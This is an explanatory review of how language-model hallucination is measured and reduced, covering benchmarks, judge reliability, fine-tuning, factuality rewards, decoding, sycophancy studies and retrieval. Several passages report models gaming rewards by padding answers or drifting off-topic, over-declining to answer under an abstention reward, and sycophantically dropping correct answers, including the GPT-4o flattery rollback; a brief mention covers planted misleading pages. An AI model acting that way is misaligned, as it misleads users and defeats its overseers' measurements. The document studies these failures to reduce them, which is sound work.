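Suppose an answer makes 40 claims, 36 of them supported, and $K$ is 64. Precision is 0.90, recall ($R_K$) is 36/64, or 0.56, and the combined score is 0.69. A longer answer with 64 supported claims out of 80 has a lower precision of 0.80, but its recall is 1, so it scores 0.89 despite having 16 unsupported claims to the shorter answer's 4. If $K$ were 36, the shorter answer would score higher, 0.95 to 0.89. The choice of $K$ therefore affects how much an extra fact counts relative to an extra error, and researchers often just set it to the median number of claims in a batch of answers.

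The older long-answer tests have become easy for good models. Without searching the web, GPT-5 models get only about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact, the question set released with SAFE. Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be harder, with 950 opening questions about court cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims. For all but the programming questions, a judge model opens the cited sources, including PDFs, and checks whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. Programming answers are instead checked for invented packages and functions.

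Of the models HalluHard tested in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, but about 30% of its claims failed. Without search, about 60% failed. Errors became more common later in the conversations, as models built on their earlier mistakes. One failed claim was that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists, but its questions had to have answers that don't change over time. HalluHard also counts a true statement with the wrong source as a hallucination, which is broader than the usual definition. The share of plainly false statements may therefore be lower than 30%.

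### Faithfulness to a supplied document

FACTS Grounding tests whether a model answers from a document it is given, as a user would expect when asking for a summary of a contract. It has 1,719 examples, each consisting of a document of up to about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document (Google DeepMind, 2024). It is now one of four parts of a suite that Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) present in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. The other parts test models on factual questions answered from memory, questions that need several web searches, and questions about images.

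Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, assess each answer in the grounding test. An answer fails if it contains a single unsupported claim or evades the question. For example, a model asked for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy in a report fails if it replies only that wind energy is clean and renewable but has some challenges. These are the scores of four leading models in December 2025.

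| Model | Supplied document | Web search | Memory | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% | 76.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% | 63.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% | 55.8% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 73.2% | 30.6% | 39.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than its predecessor on the memory and search parts, but about five points lower on staying within a document. More knowledge does not seem to help a model stay within a document, and may even make it more likely to add things. The newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that by March 2026 Gemini 3 Pro's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached 85.56% on the search part and 78.93% on the memory part.

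An answer can pass the grounding test and still be false if the document is out of date, like the federal page on Utah.

### How far to trust the judges

Language models do nearly all of this grading because people are too slow. For HalluHard, two postgraduates needed about ten hours to check roughly 120 claims.

Comparing a short reply with a reference answer is fairly easy. Wei and colleagues read 300 of their grader's decisions and disagreed with two. Replies that are roughly right are harder to grade. Haas and colleagues had the SimpleQA grader mark the same replies ten times and looked at where its grades differed. One question asks how many stars an hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913. The reference answer is 200, and a model had answered 180, based on three a minute. Their revised version of SimpleQA gives the grader an acceptable range for questions like this.

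Judging whether a document supports a long answer is much harder. Cheng and colleagues compared their judges with human ratings of 320 answers. The precision and recall they report imply that people accepted 252 of the answers as grounded and rejected 68. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 ungrounded answers and wrongly rejected 42 grounded ones. GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69. A judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with the human raters 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini and 72% for GPT-5, but would have caught no errors. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to recognising grounded and ungrounded answers, on which both models scored about 65 out of 100.

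The choice of judges also affects the scores. On those 320 answers, the two current judges accept 70% on average and people accept 79%, so a grounding score of 70% doesn't mean that a person would find fault with 30% of the answers. The three models that judged the first version of the test would have accepted 86%. The change of judges probably explains most of an apparent decline on the leaderboard. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% under the old judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 74.2% under the new ones, with the same documents and requests. Comparing two models is safer when the same judges score both, though models tend to favour their own writing, which is why the test uses judges from two companies. The memory part of FACTS is graded only by a Gemini model, and Gemini 3 Pro leads it, but Cheng and colleagues got the same ranking with a mixed panel.

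Judges of atomic claims also have to find the evidence. SAFE uses only search snippets, so it can miss support in a table or footnote, or accept a claim because an ambiguous snippet seems to match. In the HalluHard check, the two postgraduates agreed on whether the source supported the content for 92.5% of claims. SAFE agreed with their joint verdict on 81.8%, and the HalluHard judge, which uses full texts, on 87.9%. The check covered about 120 claims from ten answers, all about research papers, so the gap between SAFE and the HalluHard judge is only about seven claims.

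Errors of this size can hide the differences researchers want to measure. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of training a model to be more accurate. Changing the judge, the source of evidence or the value of $K$ affected the scores more than any training method did.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Reference answers can be wrong too. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the set was faulty. For instance, reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in two different years.

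The rate of wrong reference answers is probably higher among the questions that models fail, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the reference is wrong. Haas and colleagues filtered SimpleQA towards harder questions, then checked the remaining 1,218 for conflicting sources and removed 145. Together with the acceptable ranges for numbers, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0% to 58.4% without any change to the model. Their cleaned set may still contain mistakes. One example in the paper gives 33.77 as the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, but that is the city's longitude. Its latitude is about 14 degrees south.

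Near-duplicate questions also distort scores. The original SimpleQA has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model could gain more than two percentage points by memorizing one obscure list.

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data, and a model may then score well by remembering them. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. Keeping some questions private makes leaks easier to detect. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. This is good evidence against widespread leakage, though one or two models could have seen the public questions without changing the average much.

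### Claims that don't matter

Counting every claim equally can give a good score to a bad answer. An answer to the Utah voter might make nine correct statements about identification and polling places but give the wrong deadline. FActScore would rate it 0.9, the same as an answer with the right deadline and one wrong opening hour.

Scoring answers by precision also rewards padding. Amatya and colleagues found that removing claims irrelevant to the request lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every training method that produced long answers. One of those methods rewarded a model for each claim that evidence supported, relevant or not, and 36% of the biographies the model then wrote contained irrelevant claims. SAFE's relevance check was meant to prevent this, but VeriScore, a paper introducing a later tool, argued that the check also removed many claims worth checking.

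For the image part of FACTS, people instead list the facts that a satisfactory answer to each question must include. An answer passes only if it covers them and contradicts nothing, so a model can't make up for leaving out a required deadline by adding true statements about opening hours. A small error can still fail an answer. One model described a mural of the alphabet correctly in every essential respect but failed because it put the artist's signature in the wrong place. Because people have to write each list in advance, the method works only for a fixed set of questions, not for whatever a user asks.

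## Training and checking methods that reduce false statements

Scoring an answer claim by claim shows how much of it is wrong. Developers can use those scores to train a model or to decide which parts of a draft to rewrite. Ordinary training on example answers sometimes makes a model less accurate.

### Teaching a model new facts

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. People or other models write the example answers, which sometimes contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether such facts do harm. To estimate what Google's PaLM 2-S already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time collected its most likely answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if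 the right answer never appeared. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on the test questions fell as it learned them. A linear formula fits the results closely:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of all training examples that are known facts the model has learned to answer in training, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. If half the examples are unknown, a model should score about 40.6% when it has learned only the known half, and about 36.4% once it has learned the unknown half too. The damage was far worse when Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on unknown facts until it had memorised them all. It then got only 56% right on test questions of the kind it had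 answered reliably before fine-tuning.

They found two remedies. One is to stop training early, after 5 to 10 passes through the examples instead of 50, when the model has learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. The other is to remove the unknown facts from the training set. Both protect what the model knows, but neither teaches it anything new. Keeping only the facts the model is surest of doesn't help. Training on facts it got right some of the time gave a test accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right.

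Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for a way to add facts without losing old ones. They repeated the experiment with small open models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts that the model had known peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Their remedy, self-distillation, starts by training the model briefly on known facts and saving a frozen copy, called the teacher. Training then continues on all the facts, with a penalty for drifting away from the teacher's predictions:

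$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \text{divergence}(\text{teacher},\, \text{model})$$

With this penalty, accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. If a developer doesn't need to add facts, a simpler option is to update only the model's attention layers, which move information between words. The model then learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. Both methods also worked when training on 15,000 general instructions from a public dataset, where accuracy fell by 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

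Fine-tuning a language model on new facts can cause mistakes about facts it already knew. One explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to answer whether or not it knows. Another is that new facts use up limited storage. Kaplan and colleagues tested both explanations by training models on invented facts about made-up names and random codes. After learning that a fictional city called "Bergadena" was in Greece, a model started making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. A million facts about random codes caused almost no such mistakes. If storage or a habit of answering were the main cause, the codes should have caused mistakes too. The more likely cause is that similar names share parts of the model's internal representation. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may have more capacity to represent similar names separately.

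*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that mixing old facts back into the training data only partly prevents a model from forgetting them when it is fine-tuned on new ones. It suggests that this is why developers rarely fine-tune models to add knowledge. If a state sets a new registration deadline, fetching the state's page takes less work than fine-tuning and doesn't risk making the model forget other facts.

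### Rewarding accurate answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. It is harder for a long factual answer, which has no single correct version to compare it with. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe a method developed at Meta that uses claim checking as the score. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with about 4,000 questions:

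1. The model writes four answers to the same question, each after a stretch of written reasoning.
2. A larger model splits each answer into claims.
3. A program searches Google for each claim, and the larger model decides whether the results support it.
4. A formula turns the verdicts into a reward for each answer.
5. The algorithm subtracts the average of the four rewards from each one, then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers above the average become more likely and the others less likely.

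For example, if the four rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7. The algorithm then reinforces the first answer, discourages the last two and has little effect on the second.

Rewarding precision favours short answers. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on whichever of ten answers had the highest precision, precision rose from 45% to 56%, but the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. They then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, choosing pairs of similar length so that training wouldn't favour brevity. Precision reached 68%, but a GPT-4o judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 38% of the time.

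A model can also stay long and accurate by changing the subject. When Chen and colleagues asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and continued with many correct facts about immigration law. Their reward therefore has a term for detail and a term for relevance:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

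Here $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ is the number with support. The last term adds $\mu$ if a judge model rates the answer above one from the model before training. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count. The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also penalizes very short answers. A single supported claim scores only 1/2, while 45 supported claims out of 50 score 45/51, or about 0.88.

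The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The last column is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
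| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward that gave the best precision and plenty of detail also produced the answers the judge liked least, because the model had added true general statements with little bearing on the question. The relevance term fixed this but lowered precision by a few points. The detail term is optional, and the paper's main model was trained without it. Giving it too much weight brings the problem back. With $\lambda = 0.1$, going from 20 supported claims to 40 raises the reward as much as about seven points of precision would, so the model is rewarded for padding its answers.

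*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guards against reward gaming in a different way, by drawing up a checklist of facts for each question before training and penalising overly long answers. Other rewards depend on how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

Halving the number of unsupported claims without making answers less helpful is a substantial gain for an 8-billion-parameter model. The gain probably comes more from choosing safer claims than from new knowledge, since the reward scores an answer without supplying the correct facts. The method needs a lot of computing power. Chen and colleagues cut the checking time from two minutes per answer to under five seconds, but this took 32 high-end processors, as many as the training itself. They also had no people check the final answers, and they measured the improvement with the same claim-checking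 procedure they used in training, though with different models running it. Amatya and colleagues found that a change of judge or evidence source can matter more than the training method, so the 23-point gain in precision may be smaller on other tests.

Reinforcement learning without a factuality reward may make models less factually accurate. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models, trained mainly on mathematics and code to work through problems in writing, with similar models that lacked this training. DeepSeek-R1's precision was 10 points lower than DeepSeek-V3's, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points lower than Qwen 2.5 32B's. These models are now old, and the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference.

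### Correcting a finished draft

Claim checking can also improve an answer without changing the model that wrote it. FactCorrector, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built at IBM, splits a draft into atomic claims and searches for passages about each one. A language model classifies each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it, and compares the passages with each other in the same way.

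The system then combines these judgments in a graph. Each claim starts with a 50% probability of being true, and a passage from a reliable source starts with a high probability, such as 99%. Support and contradiction raise or lower the claims' probabilities. A claim that ends above 50% counts as true, one below 50% as false, and one at exactly 50% as unverified. A second model receives the draft, the false and unverified claims, and the evidence about the false ones, and writes a new version. The system keeps the new version only if its precision is higher, and repeats the process until precision reaches a target or stops improving. In the paper's worked example, one rewrite raised precision from 0.42 to 0.93, though the new text still contained a false claim.

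An earlier system, RAC, corrects each claim using only the passages found for that claim. The graph lets FactCorrector use evidence found for one claim to correct another, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues credit this for its better results. But they use the same assessment tool to guide the corrections and to grade them, so if the tool makes a mistake, it can cause a bad correction and then score it as an improvement. Their new dataset of 17,522 questions and answers has a similar weakness, because FactCorrector produced the corrected answers.

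The system also deletes claims it can't verify, which raises precision even when the claims are true and the search missed the evidence. Trusting official sources can also introduce errors. If the draft gives Utah's correct deadline of 23 October and the search returns only the outdated federal page, the system is likely to "correct" it to 4 October. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues included a useful test for this kind of error, in which a good corrector should leave 100 true claims unchanged even though each comes with both supporting and conflicting evidence.

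Every round repeats the claim extraction, searches and comparisons, so the user must either wait or read an unchecked draft. The delay matters less for a long report than for a quick question.

### Steering the choice of words

A false word early in an answer can lead to more errors, because the model then writes text that fits it. Decoding methods try to prevent this by changing how the software picks each word from the model's predictions. *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal from inside the model to guide this choice.

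A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Ryu and colleagues switched off part of the processing in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the probability of correct answers fell. In Llama 3.1 8B, layers 12 to 18 mattered most. For any candidate word $v$, the signal is the difference these layers make:

$$\delta(v) = \log p(v) - \log p_{\text{off}}(v)$$

where $p_{\text{off}}$ is the probability with the layers switched off. The signal is high for names and numbers and close to zero for words such as "the". It also has extreme spikes, and these are more common for false words than for true ones. Calculating it exactly would mean running the model twice for every word, so the team trained a small add-on to estimate it from a single run. Their system, DESCAPE, keeps several possible continuations at once and scores each next word by

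$$\log p(v) - \alpha \max(0,\, \hat\delta(v) - \tau) + \gamma\,\mathbb{1}[\tau_{\text{fact}} \le \hat\delta(v) < \tau]$$

The second term penalises a word whose estimated signal $\hat\delta$ is above the danger threshold $\tau$, and the third rewards a word whose signal is in the moderate range typical of true facts. In one example, the model first ranked a wrong answer, "Finland", highest. The penalty lowered its rank, and the system wrote the correct answer, "Estonia".

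The results vary widely between models. Each pair shows the score with ordinary decoding and then with DESCAPE.

| Model | Biographies (FActScore) | True and informative (TruthfulQA) | Exact match (TriviaQA) | Exact match (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.1 → 67.2 | 44.4 → 48.5 | 35.7 → 39.8 | 10.1 → 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.0 → 47.9 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 35.2 → 41.2 | 0.3 → 0.5 |
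| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.7 → 40.8 | 39.7 → 42.2 | 48.1 → 49.6 | 11.1 → 8.0 |

The 20-point gain on biographies appears in only one of the three models. Some of the other gains come from beam search, a standard technique that keeps several possible continuations, rather than from the signal. Beam search alone gave Mistral the same 41.2 on TriviaQA and a slightly better score on biographies. Llama's drop on Natural Questions is probably less serious than it looks, because a more lenient score that gives credit for partly matching words fell by less than two points. This suggests that many answers had the right content in different wording.

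DESCAPE slows generation by only about 10%, far less than searching the web for every claim would. But it needs access to the model's internal layers, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. It also can't supply a fact the model never learned or detect that a law has changed since training.

### Choosing between accuracy and detail

All these methods trade some detail for accuracy, and the right balance depends on the reader. Someone planning around a legal deadline may want only what is nearly certain, while someone exploring a topic may accept a few errors. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set the balance by choosing what share of the statements should be correct, such as 90%.

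Simply adding this request to the prompt didn't work. The share of Mistral 7B's biographies that were at least 90% correct fell from 5.5% to 3.8%. Gong and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on examples made from its own answers. They split each answer into facts, asked the model whether each fact was true, and used the probability it gave to the word "True" as its confidence. They then removed the least confident facts one at a time until a check against Wikipedia showed that the remaining text met the target. GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a paragraph. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% produced 3,302 training examples about 450 people.

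After training, the model no longer needs the filtering step, so an answer takes no longer than usual. On 183 new people, the share of biographies that were entirely correct rose from 0% to 23.6% when the user asked for 100% accuracy. When the target was 90%, 12.6% of biographies met it, and when it was 80%, 18.7% did.

The model still misses its target most of the time. When a user asks for 90% accuracy, it meets that target only 12.6% of the time. The user would do better to ask for 100%, because an entirely correct answer also meets the 90% target, and the model would then meet it at least 23.6% of the time. The setting does make the model more cautious, but it doesn't guarantee the chosen percentage.

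### Why models agree with users

Sycophancy means agreeing with the user instead of answering accurately. A claim checker may miss it, because the model often gives the right answer first and changes it only when the user objects.

A likely cause is training on people's ratings, which tend to favour agreement. Suppose two answers are equally well written, but one accepts the user's mistake and the other corrects it, and raters choose the agreeable one 60% of the time. A reward model like WebGPT's would learn to score the agreeable answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4 points. This difference is small, but a system that always keeps the highest-scoring answer will choose the agreeable one every time. Training can thus make a model consistently accept users' mistakes even if raters only mildly prefer such answers.

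In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The results of its standard tests had looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

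Training a model to be warm may be another cause, besides users' ratings. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* article by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which reports that such training can make a model both less accurate and more sycophantic. A company that wants a friendly chatbot for good reasons can therefore end up with a less truthful one.

### The UNESCO study of climate answers

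In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London published a study of how chatbots answer questions about climate change. It covered up to 33 models, nine datasets, 13 languages and 656 questions about climate policy, according to Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*.

In the sycophancy test, the researchers challenged 15 models on answers they had got right, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming to be experts, and finally by presenting made-up evidence. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that every model abandoned some correct answers and that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement.

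That last figure doesn't mean that models gave in to 80% of challenges. On textbook-style questions, the best models started with an accuracy of 88% to 96%. If accuracy in the sycophancy test started near that level, models kept more than half of their right answers through all three kinds of pressure. The timing of the changes is more worrying than the total, because most of them came before the user had offered any evidence. Becoming less sure after seeing fabricated evidence might be reasonable, since a model without a search tool may have no way to recognise that it is fabricated.

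Reports differ on how many models endorsed false climate claims. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that repeated prompting made every model confirm false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Global Issues, which carries the UN's own news report, says that only some models endorsed claims like that one, and this more cautious account is safer to rely on.

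The study also found weaknesses when the models were under no pressure. Even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time when asked whether evidence supported or contradicted a claim. When asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects, the models averaged 33.8%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili. A chatbot that explains the greenhouse effect correctly in English may therefore be much less reliable when asked in Swahili or asked what a policy would do.

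The rate of sycophancy depends heavily on the subject in other tests too. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of questions about images, measured GPT-5.4-Mini's sycophancy rate in single-message tests at 61% for pathology images and 19% for a set about social bias. A single score for a model is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave on a new topic.

### Resisting pressure while accepting corrections

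A model that changes its answer isn't always being sycophantic, since it may have only guessed right the first time. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) therefore counts only multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly and still gets right when the options are reordered. Even on these questions, the user's wrong opinions changed some of the model's answers, and they changed more when the user repeated the opinion over several messages.

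The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to defer to the user. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested this on three models with questions in which the user stated a false belief. The instruction raised Qwen's share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points, with the largest gain when the model reasoned before answering. The study also distinguishes adopting the user's false belief from becoming unsure about a correct answer. Reasoning first made this uncertainty less common in all three models.

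Developers can also reduce sycophancy by training models on simple synthetic data, as shown in earlier work cited by *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026). The examples include a user's opinion that is unrelated to the right answer, so agreeing with the user doesn't help the model answer correctly.

These remedies can go too far. A model that never changes its answer would reject valid corrections, yet it would get a perfect score on a test that challenges only correct answers, as the UNESCO study did. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and users object to 9 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, proposing the correct answer for each of the 6. A chatbot that always gives in would end up with 87 right answers, one that never gives in would stay at 90, and one that checks each objection and settles 12 of the 15 correctly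 would reach 93.

Tests therefore need to include valid corrections as well as false ones, and a model needs a way to tell them apart. Suppose a model tells a user in Utah, "No, the deadline was 4 October." The user might reply, "My county clerk says I have until the 23rd." A model instructed to stand firm would keep its wrong answer, while one that habitually agrees would give the right date only because the user objected. Searching for Utah's current election calendar would settle the question.

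## Finding evidence and giving it to the model

Searching for Utah's election calendar helps only if the software finds the current version and puts the line with the deadline in the model's prompt. Most systems split documents into passages, score each passage for relevance to the question, rescore the best ones more carefully, and add a few of them to the prompt.

### From documents to a prompt

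Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 100-word passages. Short passages make it easier to pick out the relevant text, but they can lose the context that gives it meaning. For example, splitting a list of state deadlines may leave "received 11 days before the election" in one passage and its heading, "Utah", in the passage before. Longer passages avoid this but add more irrelevant text to the prompt. Many systems compromise by letting neighbouring passages overlap.

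A keyword search scores a passage $d$ by the words it shares with the query $q$. In simplified form, the score is

$$\text{score}(q, d) = \sum_{w \in q} \ln\frac{N}{n_w} \cdot \frac{f_w}{f_w + k}$$

where $N$ is the number of passages in the collection, $n_w$ is how many of them contain the word $w$, $f_w$ is how often $w$ appears in this passage, and $k$ is a constant, often about 1.2. BM25, the standard formula, also corrects for the length of the passage. Rare words count for more. In a million passages, "Utah" might appear in 1,000 and get a weight of 6.9, while "the" appears in 900,000 and gets 0.1. Repetition soon stops helping: one mention of "Utah" earns 45% of its weight, and three mentions earn 71%.

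Keyword scoring misses a page that says "sign up" when the query says "register". Vector search handles this better. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

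Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system computes the passages' vectors in advance, so at search time it only has to compute the query's. But a passage can be close in meaning to the query and still not answer it. A passage about Utah's June deadline and one about its October deadline may have almost identical vectors because their subjects are so similar. Many systems therefore run both vector search and keyword search and merge the results.

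Next, a reranker processes the question and each candidate passage together and gives the passage a new score. This is more accurate than comparing vectors computed separately, but much too slow for millions of passages, so the system does it only for the top hundred or so. The system then adds the best few to the prompt, ideally with each page's address and date, because without the date the model can't detect that a page is old.

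### The original formula and what replaced it

In Lewis and colleagues' system, the model considered each retrieved passage separately and then averaged the results:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is a possible answer and $z$ is a passage. The first factor is the weight the retriever gives the passage, and the second is the probability of the answer given that passage. The formula is approximate because the sum covers only the top few passages, not the whole collection.

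Suppose the retriever gives Utah's current calendar a weight of 0.7 and the outdated federal page a weight of 0.3. With the calendar in view, the model gives "23 October" a probability of 0.9, and with the federal page only 0.1. The total is

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

If the retriever had swapped the two weights, the total would be 0.34, and the model would probably give the wrong date. Lewis and colleagues trained the part of the retriever that reads the question together with the model that writes the answer, so the retriever learned to give more weight to passages that led to right answers.

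Today's systems, which often combine a retriever and a language model that different teams trained separately, usually put all the passages into one prompt. This lets the model combine facts from several passages, which is hard when it gets only one at a time. If a user says they live in Provo, for example, one passage can supply the state and another the deadline. But the retriever's weights are no longer used to calculate the answer, so the model has to work out which passage to rely on, even when pages contradict each other or someone has planted one to mislead it. Many systems also let the model search again after reading the first results.

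### Training a model to use a search engine

The simplest way to get a model to search is to tell it how. Typical instructions, such as those for *DR Tulu* (2025), a research agent from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tell the model to search when it needs information, to answer only when it has enough for a complete response, and to support every non-trivial claim with a retrieved snippet. Other developers fine-tuned models on examples of good searching. But good examples are hard to collect in large numbers, as *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) points out, so researchers tried reinforcement learning.

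*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to search by rewarding only the final answer. The model writes out its reasoning and, if it lacks information, writes a query between two markers. The software pauses the model, runs the search, and inserts the top three passages into the text. The model then continues and can search again. It stops when it writes an answer between another pair of markers or reaches a limit on the number of turns. An answer that exactly matches the reference earns 1 point, and any other answer earns 0.

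This reward doesn't directly score the queries. When an answer is right, the algorithm makes everything the model wrote to reach it more likely, including the queries. The inserted passages are part of the same text, so Jin and colleagues exclude them from the calculation to avoid training the model on words it didn't write. With this exclusion, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.1% on seven sets of questions, compared with 34.3% without it.

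The same model averaged 30.4% with ordinary RAG, which searches once using the question itself. The gap was widest on questions that combine several facts. On MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four steps, accuracy rose from 5.8% to 19.6%. Some of the overall gain probably comes from the training, which the model used for ordinary RAG did not have, rather than from better searching. The model answered 18.1% of questions correctly from memory before training, and 27.6% after similar training without a search engine.

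### When to stop searching, and when to give up

Rewarding only right answers teaches a model to search too much. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that after 50 steps of this training, a model ran searches on almost every question, even ones it could answer from memory. Later in training, about half its searches came after it already had enough evidence. With a fixed penalty for each search, the model stopped running searches it needed, and its accuracy collapsed.

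Their solution is to have the model attempt each training question several times with search and several times without:

- If it often succeeds without searching, every search costs points.
- If it succeeds only with search, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the number in its shortest successful attempt.
- If the attempts don't settle the matter, there is no penalty.

The penalty starts only once accuracy has stopped improving, and it applies only to fully correct answers, so the model can't gain by guessing quickly. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method reached 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question, compared with 42.9% and 1.25 for Search-R1. Another method, HiPRAG, was slightly more accurate at 49.8% but used 2.19 searches per question.

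Fewer searches save time and money, but the reference answers in this training never change, so the model learns to rely on its memory whenever its memory was right in training. It doesn't learn that a registration deadline, like the one in the Utah voter's question, may have changed since then.

A model can also stop searching too early. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two earlier training methods led models to try fewer distinct queries over time. The paper's method trains the model to detect when its evidence is insufficient, and by the end of training the model averaged more than six distinct queries. This doesn't contradict Tang and colleagues, because a model can run many searches for the same information.

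Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist, and the model should say so. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a model a small reward for declining to answer. When they did this from the start of training, a reward of 0.05 made the model decline 99.9% of questions. A likely reason is that when every attempt at a hard question fails, declining is the only response that scores above average, so the algorithm reinforces it.

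They got better results with a reward that depends on the question:

$$r = 1 - p^{\gamma}$$

Here $p$ is how often an earlier version of the model got the question right, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the training encourages attempts. With $\gamma = 0.2$, declining earns a reward of 0.13 on a question the earlier version got right half the time, and 0.45 on one it got right 5% of the time. The reward also falls if the model starts declining more often than expected.

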